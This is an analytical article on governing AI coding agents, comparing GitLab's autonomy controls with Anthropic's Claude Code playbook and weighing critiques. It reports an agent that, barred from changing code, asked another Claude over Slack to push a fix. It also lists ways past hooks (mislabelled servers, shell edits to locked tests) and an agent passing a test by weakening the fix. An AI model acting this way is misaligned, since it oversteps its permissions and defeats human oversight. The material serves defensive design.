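Staples wants governed autonomy, in which an agent may try any solution within its sandbox and permissions, but deterministic checks determine whether the result proceeds. For example, a company can have GitLab scan every change and hold any with a critical vulnerability until a designated person approves it. The same scan result leads to the same decision, however convincing the agent's explanation is. Anthropic's coding agent has a comparable feature called hooks, which run a company's own commands at set points in the agent's work.

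A deterministic check can still be wrong. If the scan doesn't look for card numbers in log files, it will miss them every time. AI judgement can also affect a process that looks deterministic. GitLab's agents can dismiss security findings they classify as false alarms. If a company lets them do this before the rule counts critical findings, the rule is only as reliable as the agents' judgement.

GitLab (2026) published the GitLab Security Standard on 6 October for security and engineering leaders. GitLab says that under the standard, agents gain autonomy in stages, as a company confirms that the controls for each stage work. The standard also includes composite identity, temporary sandboxes and a record of every action. GitLab says it has five controls but doesn't list them in the announcement.

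The online shop could apply this principle to its photo-resizing tool. It might start by letting an agent propose changes. The shop could then submit a deliberately broken change to check that the pipeline rejects it, and practise restoring the previous version before letting the agent merge changes by itself. It might let the agent release new versions only after both controls had worked several times.

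The deliberately broken change is needed to show that the control works, because a control that has never stopped anything may simply not have met a bad change. GitLab's engineers had the same worry about their new rate limits.

The standard's main measure, the time between detecting a vulnerability and verifying its fix, doesn't show whether an agent is ready for more autonomy. A company could fix its vulnerabilities quickly while its agents kept adding new ones. To decide how much autonomy to give an agent, the company would also need to know how often the agent's changes cause problems and how reliably the controls catch them.

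### A record of the work

When people write software, a security team can usually inspect the finished change, the build and the running application, but much of what the developer did along the way leaves no record. In a September article, GitLab's head of security sees an advantage in agents because software can record the files they read, the tools and commands they use, the credentials they receive, the systems they reach and the approvals they get (GitLab, 2026).

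GitLab attributes each prompt, tool call and action to both the agent and the user who started it. If an agent deletes a test, for example, the company can find out who gave it the task, what it read beforehand and who approved the result. The company can also look for other changes the same agent made.

In its June announcement, GitLab also offered a view of agents' reasoning. That may help an investigator, but a model's explanation of what it did is weaker evidence than a log of the commands it ran. Even a complete log doesn't show that a change was correct, or how carefully someone reviewed it, because a reviewer who approves a change without reading it leaves much the same entry as one who spends an hour on it.

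### One change from request to production

Suppose the shop uses an outside package to read messages from its bank, and attackers start exploiting a flaw in the package. A security engineer asks an agent to fix the problem. The agent queries Orbit and finds that both the payment form and the gift-card page use the package.

The package's makers released a safe version yesterday, and the agent tries to install it. GitLab's Dependency Firewall, which checks packages against a company's rules before they enter a build, blocks the fix because the shop bars any version less than a week old. The rule is sensible because attackers sometimes publish malicious updates. The security engineer checks where the new version came from and has to decide whether installing it is riskier than waiting.

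The engineer allows an exception. The pipeline then builds the application, and a test fails because the new version reports amounts in pounds, while the old one used pence. The agent corrects the code, and the pipeline repeats the tests and security scans. This part of the example follows GitLab's *Security at machine speed. Control at every step* (2026), in which developers see the agent's change, its explanation and the pipeline results in one merge request.

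A payment developer reviews and approves the change. The shop then sends the new version to a small group of customers before the rest. This is called a canary release, and it is one of the options in GitLab's *Continuous Integration and Delivery (CI/CD)*. If payments start to fail for that group, the team can restore the old version before the problem reaches everyone else.

| Step | What the shop checks | What can stop the change | What the record contains |
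|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The permissions that the engineer and agent share | A missing permission | The prompt and the identities of both |
| Finding the affected code | The engineer's access to each project | Lack of access to an affected project | The agent's queries |
| Installing the safe version | The package's age, licence and known flaws | A firewall rule | The agent's commands and tool calls |
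| Pipeline | The build, tests and security scans | A failed test or a critical finding | The results of each run |
| Review | The change, explanation and pipeline results | The reviewer or a required approver | Comments and approvals |
| Release | Payments by the first group of customers | A rise in failed payments | The version released and how it behaved |

The agent does most of the work, but people make three decisions. One person allows the exception, another approves the merge request, and someone decides how many failed payments should stop the release. The shop could make that limit automatic, but a person would still have to choose the number.

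### What companies can use now

Companies can already use much of this, but some of the controls are at an earlier stage than the agents. The table gives the latest status GitLab has announced for each part.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Orbit | Generally available since 29 October to GitLab.com customers on the Premium and Ultimate plans; other types of installation to follow |
| Duo Agent Platform, with ready-made and custom flows | Generally available |
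| MCP server for outside agents | Generally available since version 19.5, released on 15 October |
| Secrets Manager | Generally available |
| Security Standard | Published on 6 October |
| Scheduled work by agents | Beta |
| Agents that fix findings from scans of a company's own code | Beta in August |
| Artifact Central, which manages packages in one place | Beta in October |
| Dependency Firewall | Early access in October |
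| Impact Analytics, which compares spending on agents with their results | Early access in October |
| Governance for Agents | Private beta in June |
| Code store rebuilt for large numbers of agents | Private beta in June |
| Giving an agent a whole goal from chat, a code editor or Slack | Announced; available from the command line |

InfoQ's *GitLab 19.5 Makes Agentic Development a Governed Part of the DevOps Platform* (2026) presents the MCP server as central to version 19.5 because it lets agents from other suppliers work with GitLab. It is less clear where Governance for Agents, which GitLab announced as covering identity, policy, approval and audit, fits among the company's products. By October, GitLab was describing composite identity, sandboxes and the record of agents' actions as features of the Duo Agent Platform, which is generally available.

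The shop could therefore use released products for most of the work in the package example, including Orbit's search, the pipeline and the approvals. The firewall that blocked the new version was still in early access in October, so many companies would need another tool for that check.

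## Anthropic's plan for rebuilding software development

Anthropic's playbook covers much of the same ground as Staples's essay, but gives practical instructions. Each of its twelve "plays" is a change that a company can make to one stage of its software process. Anthropic wrote them for large companies, especially regulated ones, that already use Claude Code.

Like Staples, Anthropic argues that companies' current processes date from a time when writing code was the slowest step, and that the steps around it, which still run at human speed, are now the constraint. For example, exceptions to a rule still go to committees that meet weekly or monthly, so a change that took an afternoon to write can wait a month for a decision.

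Anthropic gives the example of a security team with only enough staff to check what human developers produce. A regulated company can't let that team's queue grow or ship code that nobody has checked properly, so its security checks have to speed up along with its coding. Anthropic wants companies to keep the purposes of their old controls but enforce them in new ways.

### From a customer's phone call to a release

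Anthropic divides software development into planning, design, building, testing, deployment and maintenance. Each stage ends when someone commits a file to the company's version-controlled repository, and the next begins when a person or agent reads it. The playbook's example is an insurer whose customers keep phoning to ask about the status of their claims. Staff spend about a third of their call time on these questions.

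An employee in claims operations describes the problem to Claude, which asks who is affected, what limits apply and what success would look like. Claude then writes a short file, `intent.md`. In it, Claude proposes that the insurer's website show customers the status of their claim, the next step and the expected date. Claude rules out putting any new personal data in the web session and leaves open whether outside loss adjusters, who assess damage for insurers, also need access. The employee corrects the file and commits it.

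The product owner, who decides what the team builds, accepts the intent and asks Claude to turn it into a specification, `spec.md`. Claude applies the company's security, brand and design rules while it writes, and flags any that conflict. The product owner takes each conflict to the person responsible for the rule before engineers see the specification.

An engineer then works with Claude in plan mode and commits the result as `plan.md`. The example plan includes a warning that the insurer's claims system accepts only 50 requests a second, so the website must store and reuse recent answers. It also requires proof that the work is right, in the form of tests for the four possible states of a claim and a screenshot that matches the approved design. Anthropic considers a plan finished when an engineer who never saw the conversation could carry it out.

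Claude writes the code and tests, and updates the plan if the work departs from it. Review findings go into the pull request. The files and the pull request show who asked for the change, what the agent produced and who approved it, so the team creates much of the evidence Staples wants as it works.

Each later check in the chain compares the work with an earlier file, so a mistake in the first file can pass through all of them. For example, if customers mostly phone because they don't understand why a claim is taking so long, a page that correctly shows "in progress" will pass every test, but the calls will continue. The product owner's reading of the intent is the main protection against this.

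After the release, a script with no AI monitors a figure such as the share of requests that fail. It calculates how far the figure is from its recent average in standard deviations, a measure of how much the figure usually varies. At one standard deviation, the script only logs the reading. At two, it starts Claude, which may investigate but not change anything. At three, Claude may open a pull request or run a procedure the company has already approved, such as restoring the previous version. Claude records its findings in a new `intent.md`, and the process starts again.

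Some of those alarms will be false. If the script's hourly readings were independent and normally distributed, a healthy service would cross two standard deviations about once a day and three about once every 15 days. At Anthropic, the engineer responsible for the service sorts through the findings and uses the dismissed ones to adjust the limits.

### Skills and hooks

Claude needs to know how the company works, so Anthropic recommends keeping the basics in a file called `CLAUDE.md`, which Claude reads at the start of every session. The file contains what a new colleague would need on the first day, along with mistakes Claude has made twice. Anthropic's example includes a rule against changing dependency versions, because another team is responsible for them.

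A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of task, which Claude loads when such a task comes up. Anthropic's sample skill for code that other systems can call requires every request to be authenticated and bars personal data from log files. An agent that followed it would avoid the mistake in the earlier example, where the shop's payment form wrote card numbers to a log. But a skill is only advice, and Claude might not load it, or might load it and still get something wrong.

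Hooks are stricter than skills. They are the company's own scripts, which run at set points in Claude Code's work, and Claude doesn't decide whether they run. Before the agent edits a file or runs a command, a hook can allow the action, block it or ask a person to approve it. For a rule that must always hold, Anthropic recommends using both a skill and a hook, because the skill makes violations rare and the hook makes them nearly impossible.

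A hook can only block what its author anticipated. The playbook's sample hook for releases stopped any command containing both "deploy" and "production" unless someone had set a release approval. A command that ran a script called `release.sh` would have passed without one.

In *Hooks as approval gates*, a later version of Anthropic's course, the hook monitors the release tool itself. It allows releases to the development environment and prompts the engineer to confirm releases to staging, where the company tries out new versions. It blocks a production release unless the company's records contain an approved change ticket for that exact version.

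Anthropic lists ways around this version too. The hook identifies each environment by its server's name, and whoever adds a server chooses the name, so someone could label the production server as the development one. An engineer can also change the script's result by altering the environment it runs in. Anthropic therefore advises companies to have the production server check the ticket as well. This is the stronger control because the server can refuse an unapproved release no matter which agent or person requests it.

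Companies can put hooks in central settings that engineers can't edit. Anthropic's sample settings for a regulated company allow only these hooks to run. As a side effect, this switches off any hooks that teams keep in their own repositories, including the one that stops an agent from rewriting tests. The sample also disables auto mode, which the playbook expects to become normal for routine work.

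An agent may also get around its limits through another agent. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes an agent at the company that could investigate incidents but not change code. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude over Slack, unprompted, and asked it to push a fix. A human reviewer caught the change. Clinton concluded that companies should limit an agent's access and actions, including its access to other agents, rather than rely on the instructions it is given.

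### A test that the agent can't change

For bug fixes, the playbook has an answer to the risk that an agent will weaken a project's own tests.

Suppose an agent is fixing the shop's double charges. It first writes a test that submits one payment twice, then runs it on the faulty code. The test should fail because it finds two charges, not because of an unrelated problem such as a missing database. The agent starts on the fix only after someone commits the test, and a hook blocks changes to test files until the agent has finished.

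The order matters because a test written after the fix may pass even if it can't detect the bug. Locking the test stops the agent from rewriting it to expect two charges. The agent wrote the test, so an engineer should read it before locking it, which takes much less time than reading the whole fix.

Anthropic calls a test like this proof that the bug is gone. That is a little too strong, because the test only shows that the bug no longer occurs in the case it covers. The agent could pass the test by rejecting any second payment for the same amount, so the shop would need another test for genuine repeat purchases.

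The hook must also cover every way of changing a file, because if it covers only Claude's editing tool, the agent could still rewrite the test with a command. Anthropic's alternative is for reviewers to reject any fix that changes a test. The CI pipeline could automate that check, which would work however the agent made the edit.

GitLab has a similar but broader rule for its engineers. Its *AI-Assisted Development Playbook*, a handbook page, tells them to write a failing test before every feature as well as every bug fix. The agent can then use the test to check whether it has finished.

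### Checking the agent after a change of model or instructions

A company can change how its agents behave without changing its own software, for instance by switching to a new model or rewriting a skill. Ordinary tests check the product, so they may not show that the agents have become worse at their work.

Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* recommends collecting 20 to 50 real tasks from recent work. Each becomes an evaluation, or "eval", with the request given to the agent and checks on the result, for example that the tests pass and that the agent followed a particular policy. The pipeline runs the whole set on a schedule and whenever someone changes the agent's instructions, skills or hooks. If a new version of a skill lowers the pass rate, someone has to review it before it merges. The team also adds an eval after each production incident.

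Twenty tasks are few enough for luck to matter. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each task would score 80% or lower in about 13% of runs. With 50 tasks, it would score that low in only about 2.5% of runs. A company with a small set should therefore run each task several times before blaming a new skill for a lower score. It will also have to replace tasks that become too easy as models improve.

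### Who reviews and who approves

When someone opens a pull request, Claude reviews it in three passes. The first looks for bugs and the second for security problems. The third compares the change with the specification, the plan and the company's design principles. A technical lead writes the instructions for these passes in a file called `REVIEW.md`. Anthropic's sample file reserves the label "Important" for findings that would break something, leak data or breach a policy. It allows at most five minor findings per review, so that they don't bury the serious ones.

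By default, these findings neither approve a pull request nor block it. A code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code, still has to approve it, and the agent that wrote the change cannot. Claude can respond to comments and fix failed checks until the pull request needs only that approval. A release manager must separately authorise the release to production.

Elsewhere in the playbook, Anthropic says people should review only regulated and critical code. The two rules are compatible if a code owner can approve a routine change by considering its purpose, its risk and the test results, without reading every line. Even at ten minutes each, approving fifty pull requests this way would take a code owner more than eight hours.

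Anthropic's own practice is looser than the approval rule in its playbook. Clinton reports that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges, and that the company sorts its code by risk. For some of it, Claude reviews and merges changes without a person approving each one, and people later check a sample weighted towards the riskier changes. Other codebases require strict human approval throughout. A new AI reviewer starts in "shadow mode", in which people must approve its comments, and the security team tests it by trying to slip malicious changes past it.

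### Where Staples agrees and where he differs

Staples calls the playbook a practical description of how the work changes, and much of it fits his own proposals. Anthropic's incident evals turn failures into tests, as he proposes, and its hooks are the kind of deterministic checks he wants. In both accounts, people concentrate on the decisions that need judgement, and each change leaves a record.

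GitLab and Anthropic set different long-term limits on agents' autonomy. GitLab's engineering department is working towards a process with no person in the loop. Under Anthropic's playbook, an agent may do everything up to the production release but can't authorise the release itself. The difference is smaller in practice because of how Anthropic already merges some of its own code.

GitLab's essay and Anthropic's plays differ more over where a company should keep its controls. In the essay, Staples wants them to be independent of any one model or agent. Anthropic's plays put Claude in every stage and have the company set many of its controls in Claude Code. These include the hooks, the sandbox, and the lists of commands an agent may run and outside servers it may contact.

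Those settings don't apply when an engineer uses a different coding agent. Nearly all the organisations in GitLab's survey used more than one AI coding tool, so an insurer could spend months perfecting its Claude Code settings and still have half its agents working without them.

The playbook leaves some of the process outside Claude Code, though. The company's pipeline runs the tests, and the platform that stores the code, which could be GitLab, enforces the rule that a code owner must approve changes. The script that monitors production contains no model. The company can also keep its official records in an existing system such as Jira, a tool for tracking work, and give Claude only copies.

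GitLab's internal advice is to put rules in the CI pipeline instead of in written instructions to an agent. A pipeline check applies to every tool, but it runs only after the agent has done something. If an agent on an engineer's laptop reads a file of passwords and sends it to an outside address, no pipeline check can undo that, so some controls have to operate where the agent is working.

Those controls needn't come from the company that makes the agent. Clinton says Anthropic moved its engineers' coding to remote virtual machines that can contact only approved addresses. A company could run any vendor's agent on such a machine, and the network limit would still apply.

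### Using the same methods with other agents

One reply to Staples is that the playbook's methods work with any capable coding agent, whatever names Anthropic gives the files. Some teams were already using similar methods with other tools. In February, six months before the playbook came out, *The Emerging "Harness Engineering" Playbook* described a team of three OpenAI engineers that built a million-line internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, got stuck, the team looked for what was missing from the agent's working environment and added it.

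freeCodeCamp's *Agentic AI Engineering in Practice* takes readers through the six stages with a choice of Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI. The files themselves are plain text, which any of the three can read. GitLab keeps two instruction files in its main code repository, `AGENTS.md` for agents in general and `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code. That is easy enough, although someone has to make sure the two don't contradict each other.

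The rest of the playbook varies in how much work it would take to move.

| Part of the playbook | Location | Work needed to use another vendor's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intent, specification and plan | Text files in the company's repository | Almost none |
| General instructions | `CLAUDE.md` in the repository | Copy them to the file the new agent reads |
| Skills | Folders in the repository, or plugins | Repackage them and check that the new agent uses them at the right time |
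| Hooks | Claude Code's settings | Adapt them and test every decision they can make |
| Permissions and sandbox | Claude Code's central settings | Rebuild them in the new tool |
| Evals | The repository and CI pipeline | Change the command that starts the agent |
| Tests and code owner approval | The CI pipeline and code platform | None |

Hooks are harder to move to Codex than they look. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Hooks After GA*, dates their general release in Codex to 14 May. OpenAI's *Hooks* documentation describes a format very close to Anthropic's. Codex can run a script before an action and accepts the same message to block it, and administrators can enforce hooks centrally. Codex also provides two settings under Claude's names so that existing plugins will work.

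If the insurer moves its release hook to Codex and corrects the file paths, Codex should still block a production release that has no approved ticket, because it treats a "deny" decision the same way Claude Code does. But the staging rule tells the tool to ask a person, and the version of Codex that OpenAI documented in May doesn't support that decision. It reports that the hook has failed and continues with the action, whereas Claude Code refuses the release if nobody is there to answer.

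The insurer could rewrite the staging rule to block the release until someone records an approval, and OpenAI may have closed the gap since May. But an engineer who copied the hook and tested only the production rule would have no reason to suspect a problem. OpenAI also warned that hooks were only a guardrail, because Codex could often do the same work through a tool the hook didn't cover.

The playbook's working methods therefore carry over well, but the insurer needs to rebuild and test the controls for each agent. It can reduce that work by putting its most important rules outside the agent, as Anthropic advises for production releases. If the production server checks the change ticket, it will reject an unapproved release even when a hook has let it through.

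## The view that the main constraint was never writing code

Many engineers say the hard part of making software was always deciding what it should do, because requirements are vague, customers change their minds and teams misunderstand each other. They reject the premise, shared by GitLab's essay and Anthropic's playbook, that writing code used to be the slowest part. If they are right, a company that writes code ten times faster will still often build the wrong software, though it will finish sooner.

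### Essential and accidental difficulty

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made the classic version of this argument in his 1986 paper "No Silver Bullet". He distinguished essential difficulty, which comes from the problem the software has to solve, from accidental difficulty, which comes from the tools and methods people use to solve it.

When the online shop fixes its double charges, finding the right file and writing correct syntax are accidental difficulties. The essential difficulty is defining a duplicate payment. Two clicks in one second are almost certainly one purchase, and two gift cards bought a minute apart are probably two. But if a customer's connection drops, they may come back ten minutes later and pay for the same basket again, and someone at the shop has to decide what should happen.

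Brooks thought that high-level languages had already removed much of the accidental difficulty. He predicted that no single advance would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. Removing all the accidental work would produce a tenfold gain only if it had taken up at least nine-tenths of the total, by the same reasoning as Amdahl's law. Armin Ronacher makes the related point in *The Final Bottleneck* that C is easier to write than assembly, but that a badly chosen algorithm still ruins a large system.

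Thorsten Ball makes a present-day version of this argument in *Building Software Is Learning*. He says that when a team builds something new, the first attempt is almost never what the person who asked for it wanted. They see it and realise they meant something else, or the developer discovers halfway through that there are three ways to do it. Only a specification that settled every detail would prevent this, and that specification would already be a program. Ball exempts bug fixes and copies of existing features, where people know what they want.

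A company can make this mistake with a whole product. Danjou's *The $100,000 Mistake* describes how the software company Mergify spent six months on a tool to reduce the cost of CI pipelines. The idea seemed obviously good because customers' budgets were shrinking and pipelines were expensive. Mergify abandoned the tool before launch because nobody had asked for it.

Even a well-understood product requires many decisions. In *Software Abundance*, the investor who writes as saranormous asks whether ten people could now build DocuSign, a service for signing documents online. They could probably write the code, but they would spend their time on edge cases, audit records and what it means to "sign" something under different legal systems.

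Survey evidence for the objection is weaker than these examples. ITPro's *Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes* reports on a survey by Atlassian, which sells software for planning and documenting work. In it, 87% of respondents said AI helped them write code faster, but nearly three-quarters met at least as much friction as before in the rest of the process. Half said they spent too much time looking for information and attending meetings. An Atlassian executive also mentioned unclear requirements, but developers can lose hours in meetings even when they know what to build.

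Coding agents reduce some of what Brooks called essential difficulty, as well as the accidental kind. A compiler can't help define a duplicate payment, but an agent can read the shop's past complaints, propose a rule and list the cases that the rule would get wrong. Some essential difficulty is the mental labour of keeping many details consistent, and agents now do a good deal of that. But an agent can't learn from the repository whether the shop would rather refund a few double charges or turn away a few genuine customers.

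### Staples's reply

Staples accepts that deciding what to build is harder than typing code, and that important edge cases often appear only when people use the software. He replies in GitLab's essay that the objection depends on mistakes still costing as much as they used to. Teams wrote requirements documents and held architecture reviews because iteration was expensive, and a team that can build new versions cheaply can learn by trying instead.

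Brooks would have agreed with some of this. He thought customers couldn't fully specify a product until they had tried a few versions, so he recommended rapid prototypes. Ball likewise tells colleagues to show people a prototype after an hour instead of disappearing for four weeks. He also suggests spending half an hour writing down the intended approach and showing people that, so learning quickly doesn't always require code.

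Mergify's case only partly fits the reply. If an agent had built the cost-saving tool in two weeks, the company might have lost two weeks instead of six months. But it would still have had to show the tool to customers to learn of its mistake, and it could have asked them whether they wanted one before building anything.

Fowler reports that the programmer Sam Ruby, who ran a session called "Bring me a Rock", defends learning by trial. The name refers to a bad manager who rejects one rock after another without saying what kind to bring. This wastes days of work when employees do it, but Ruby thinks it is a defensible way to explore when a tireless machine brings a new rock every few minutes.

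Rejecting rocks works only if the manager can see what is wrong with them. Fowler gives the example of an application that reads someone's emails and makes a to-do list. The user can tell at once whether the list is useful, but may not think to check that the application never deletes an email it considers unimportant, or that a malicious email can't instruct it to send private information to a stranger. Fowler has some hope that agents will handle such unstated requirements, because recent models are good at finding security holes. But he thinks people can't hand over the final judgement of whether the software does what they asked.

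### A button and a data format

An agent can change the wording on the shop's "Pay" button in an hour. If the manager dislikes the result, the shop can change it back within hours. A meeting to agree on the perfect wording would take more time than trying one out, so Staples's reply works well here.

Finding out what customers prefer takes longer. Suppose 60% of customers who reach the payment page complete their purchase, and the shop wants to know whether new wording raises that to 62%. By a common rule of thumb, it needs about 9,600 customers for each version. If 1,000 customers reach the page each day, comparing two versions takes about 19 days. The agent could write ten versions in the same hour, but comparing all ten would take 96 days because the shop would still have only 1,000 customers a day to test them on.

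Suppose the shop also runs a marketplace and sends each of its 3,000 sellers a daily file of orders, which the sellers' own programs read. The format allows one delivery address per order. When customers start splitting orders between addresses, an agent can change the format in an hour too, but then every seller's program has to change. If each seller's update took half a day, the updates would take 1,500 working days in total.

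Agents could reduce that work by helping the sellers, and the shop could send files in both formats for a year. Each seller would still have to test the new format and switch at a convenient time. Careful planning is still worthwhile here, because the shop's mistakes make work for other people. Abundant code is most useful before the shop publishes the format, when the shop can try several drafts on last year's orders and show them to a few sellers.

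GitLab's engineers were similarly cautious in their rate-limit project, which replaced a system that handled every request to the main application. GitLab (2026) reports that for the second group of limits, the team moved 95 places in the code to the new system under a single pair of feature flags, and agents did the repetitive editing well. The team then ran the new system for days without enforcing its decisions, which matched the old system's. The team discovered only after switching on enforcement in production that the new code dropped an identifier in one case involving users who hadn't signed in.

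### Staples's remark about the working day

In February 2026, Staples told The New Stack, a technology news site, that coding takes only 10 to 20% of a developer's day. iTnews' *From faster coding to accelerated innovation cycles* gives a figure of 52 minutes a day, which falls within that range. In his August essay, Staples wrote that the constraint was moving away from producing code. If coding took so little of the day, it is unclear how it could have been the main constraint.

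One answer is that coding can limit output even when it takes up little of a developer's day. If developers have less than an hour a day for coding, few changes enter the system, and the company can tolerate slow tests and awkward tools. GitLab's essay describes this at Amplitude, which makes software for analysing how people use products. Amplitude put up with slow pipelines and manual set-up for years because its developers produced changes slowly. Agents removed that limit because they can write code while the developer is in a meeting.

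The two statements also use "code" in different senses. In February, Staples was talking about the time developers spend writing it, while in August he meant the whole job of turning a business aim into reliable software. Developers do much of that job while reading old code or talking to colleagues, outside the 10 to 20% of their time they spend writing code.

With the wider meaning, the statements are compatible, but the August argument then holds only if agents take over much of the thinking as well as the typing. Agents do some of that thinking when they investigate a fault or plan a change. Elsewhere in the essay, though, Staples says that the cost of typing had concealed a harder problem. That is hard to reconcile with his February figure, because developers who spent four-fifths of their day on other work would almost certainly have noticed the problem.

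### Production data

In *The AI-Native SDLC Playbook Stops at the Database*, Ariel Mashraki (2026) accepts that code is now abundant but objects that data isn't. An agent can rewrite a company's code in an afternoon, but it can't recreate the customer records the company has accumulated over years. Mashraki builds Atlas, a tool for managing database changes, so he has a product to sell, but his examples are specific enough to judge.

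In the first, a company wants to stop two accounts from using the same email address. An agent writes a database rule requiring every address to be unique. The tests pass on a development database with 40 users, the reviewer finds the three lines of code sensible, and the company deploys it. In production, the database locks the users table for 90 seconds while it checks every row. Nobody can log in, and the waiting requests pile up until other services fail too.

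In the second example, an agent adds an "on hold" status for orders and places it between "paid" and "shipped", as specified. Adding the status at the end of the list would have been instant, but adding it in the middle forces the database to copy the whole table, which takes up 600 gigabytes of a one-terabyte disk. After an hour the disk is full and the database stops accepting new data.

Neither accident destroys any records, so they are better evidence that a test on a small database can't predict what happens on a large one. Mashraki's argument about undoing mistakes rests more on cases such as deleting a column, where redeploying the old code doesn't restore the deleted data.

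Suppose the shop's agent deletes the column that records which gift card paid for each order, because no code in the repository uses it. Three hours later, a report in the accounts department fails. The team can restore the previous version of the application within minutes, but the shop has no record of the gift cards used for orders placed in those three hours. The team can recover the older values only if the backup works. Mashraki recalls that in 2017 a GitLab engineer ran a command on the wrong database server, and the company then found that none of its five backup methods had worked.

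A team can make such changes more safely by adding the new structure beside the old one, moving each program across, and deleting the old structure only when nothing uses it. That takes several releases instead of one, but agents should make the extra work easier. Mashraki thinks agents have already learned these methods but won't follow them reliably unless forced to. He wants automatic checks to reject dangerous changes. He also wants only one account to have permission to alter the database's structure, and only after checking its current state.

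He concedes that even with his tool, it is hard to tell whether any program still reads a column. The answer depends on what is running in production, as the accounts department's report shows, so looking at the proposed change won't reveal it.

Staples's third question for deciding how much autonomy a system can have is what will catch a wrong change. Mashraki's objection suggests also asking what the company can still undo after the change is caught. The shop can easily undo a bad change to its photo-resizing tool, because as long as it keeps the original pictures, it can restore the old version of the tool and resize them again. A tool that deleted the originals would be a poor candidate for autonomy, even with excellent tests.

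### Explaining a change and answering for it

In *Own the Outer Loop*, Addy Osmani (2026) argues that people are the scarce resource. Before a change reaches users, he says, someone must be able to explain why it should exist, why it is safe enough and what they will do if it is wrong. Agents can investigate, write, test and even make choices within a policy, but only people bear the consequences.

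Patrick Debois, an engineer known for his early work in the DevOps movement, which brought software development and operations together, discusses the same problem with Claude in *Trust, Accountability & AI Coding Swarms* (2026). They conclude that accountability is the new bottleneck. They discuss the programmer Steve Yegge, who had merged 44,000 lines of code that no person had looked at. Yegge could accept that risk because the project was his own and he had warned users that it would break. In a company, Claude said, somebody has to sign off the security review and answer to the regulator.

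Debois and Claude then suggest basing how much checking a change gets on the damage it could do, including whether the company could reverse it. Claude goes too far in calling the likelihood of failure basically unknowable, since a company can count how often its agents' past changes caused problems. But that count will be a poor guide to rare disasters, so it is sensible to emphasize damage.

People can't explain a change well if they don't understand it. Osmani cites a randomised trial by Anthropic in which engineers who wrote code with AI scored 50% on a test of how well they understood it, against 67% for those without AI. Most participants were junior engineers learning a new programming library with help from a chat assistant. The trial is therefore good evidence about learning, but weaker evidence about experienced developers who supervise agents in familiar systems.

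Osmani also cites a Wharton business school study in which nearly three-quarters of people accepted an AI's answer when it was wrong, and felt more confident than they would have without it. The study used reasoning puzzles rather than code, but a reviewer who relies on an agent's explanation of its own change could make the same mistake.

In the survey of developers and managers that GitLab (2026) published in June, 73% were concerned about how easily their organisations could maintain AI-generated code. The same proportion said that overall code quality had improved. Both can be true if the code works well today but organisations are unsure who will be able to change it in three years.

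GitLab's engineering department expects agents to do that work, which would make human understanding of the code less important. Ruby's view of management, as Fowler reports it, gives this idea some support. Managers often know less about the details than their employees do, so they set objectives and judge results. They answer for the team's work without reading every document it produces. The comparison is imperfect because an agent, unlike an employee, can't lose its job for misleading a manager.

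Fowler thinks people still need a mental model of the software, even if an agent has to teach it to them, because they use that model to work out what to ask for next. A shop whose staff no longer know how refunds work will struggle to decide how refunds should change. On this view, losing that understanding eventually makes the requirements problem worse too.

One response is to accept fewer changes. *The Final Bottleneck* gives the example of Pi, a coding agent whose developers automatically close pull requests from people they don't already trust. This protects the developers' attention, but they will also reject some good changes without looking at them.

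### What these views dispute

The requirements objection contradicts Staples's account of the past. If deciding what to build was always the main constraint, the constraint can't have moved from writing code to trusting it. Checking code could still be what slows many teams down now, and vague requirements make checking harder. Staples's idea of verification includes whether a change does what someone intended, and no test can establish that while the intention is unclear. But a company whose agents and reviewers spend much of their time waiting for decisions would gain little from better controls.

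Mashraki agrees with Staples that trust has become scarce and says the playbook's six stages are correct. He disputes the assumption that a company can recover from a bad change by going back to an earlier version. This point also limits Staples's reply to the requirements objection, because a team can learn from its mistakes with little harm only if it can undo them.

Osmani and Debois mostly add to Staples's thesis, which already leaves aims and final judgements to people. Their demand that someone be able to answer for each change is harder to reconcile with the engineering department's goal of having no human in the loop. Under GitLab's *Guiding Principles*, employees remain accountable for work they give to AI and should choose how much autonomy it gets. GitLab can keep people accountable without a human in the loop if an engineer answers for the system that approves changes, but that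 engineer may then have to explain a failure in code that nobody at the company has read.

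## Does more generated code become more working software?

If deciding what to build was always the hard part, companies with coding agents should be writing far more code with little increase in useful software. Staples cites Amplitude, Stripe and Spotify as early evidence of what happens in practice. All three have published their own accounts, and two have newer figures than the ones he used.

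### Amplitude's faster pipeline

Amplitude tripled the number of pull requests it shipped in six months, mostly by removing delays around the code. According to Amplitude's *How we 3×'d PRs in 6 months, and how you can too*, a CI run for the front end (the part of the product that users see) used to take about 30 minutes. The company changed the pipeline to build only the code that a change affects, ran independent steps at the same time, and replaced slow tools with faster ones. A run now takes three to four minutes. Engineers can also get a working preview of a change within about five minutes, compared with 25 minutes for the old test build.

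Amplitude then changed how it reviews code. Bugbot, an AI reviewer from the coding-tool company Cursor, checks every pull request. A risk model scores each change on factors including its size, its test coverage and whether it alters the data model. If the risk score is low and the author has dealt with the review comments, the change merges without human review. The time per pull request fell from 5.2 hours to 44 minutes.

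Some of that improvement may come from skipping human review rather than speeding it up. Suppose a change takes five hours with a human reviewer and ten minutes without one. If 80% of changes skip the reviewer, the average falls from five hours to 68 minutes, even though the reviewers work no faster. Amplitude doesn't report what share of its changes merge without human review.

The tripling is also hard to interpret because pull requests vary so much. Amplitude says that an engineer running a migration may have 100 of them open, compared with one to three for an engineer building a feature. The company used agents for several migrations it had put off for years, such as moving its screens from three competing design systems to one. This work is useful, but it can greatly increase the count without adding anything for customers. It also doesn't fit well with Amplitude's defense of the measure,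 which is that each pull request is an experiment that may show what customers want.

The most encouraging figure is the drop in bug reports, from 715 a month to 319, while the number of pull requests tripled. In GitLab's essay, Staples says this shows that a large rise in volume needn't bring a matching fall in quality, but doesn't prove that more AI-generated code makes better software.

Amplitude gives Bugbot much of the credit, but several other things changed in the same months. Cursor describes agents at Amplitude that investigate a bug as soon as a customer reports it in Slack, then write a fix. If a bug lasts for an hour instead of a month, fewer customers will run into it and report it. The migrations removed old code that had confused both people and agents, and the previews made it easier to try a change before merging it. Designers, product managers and marketers now open about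 5% of the pull requests, and some may be fixing small faults they would once have reported. The number of reports also depends on how many people use the product and how easy it is to complain.

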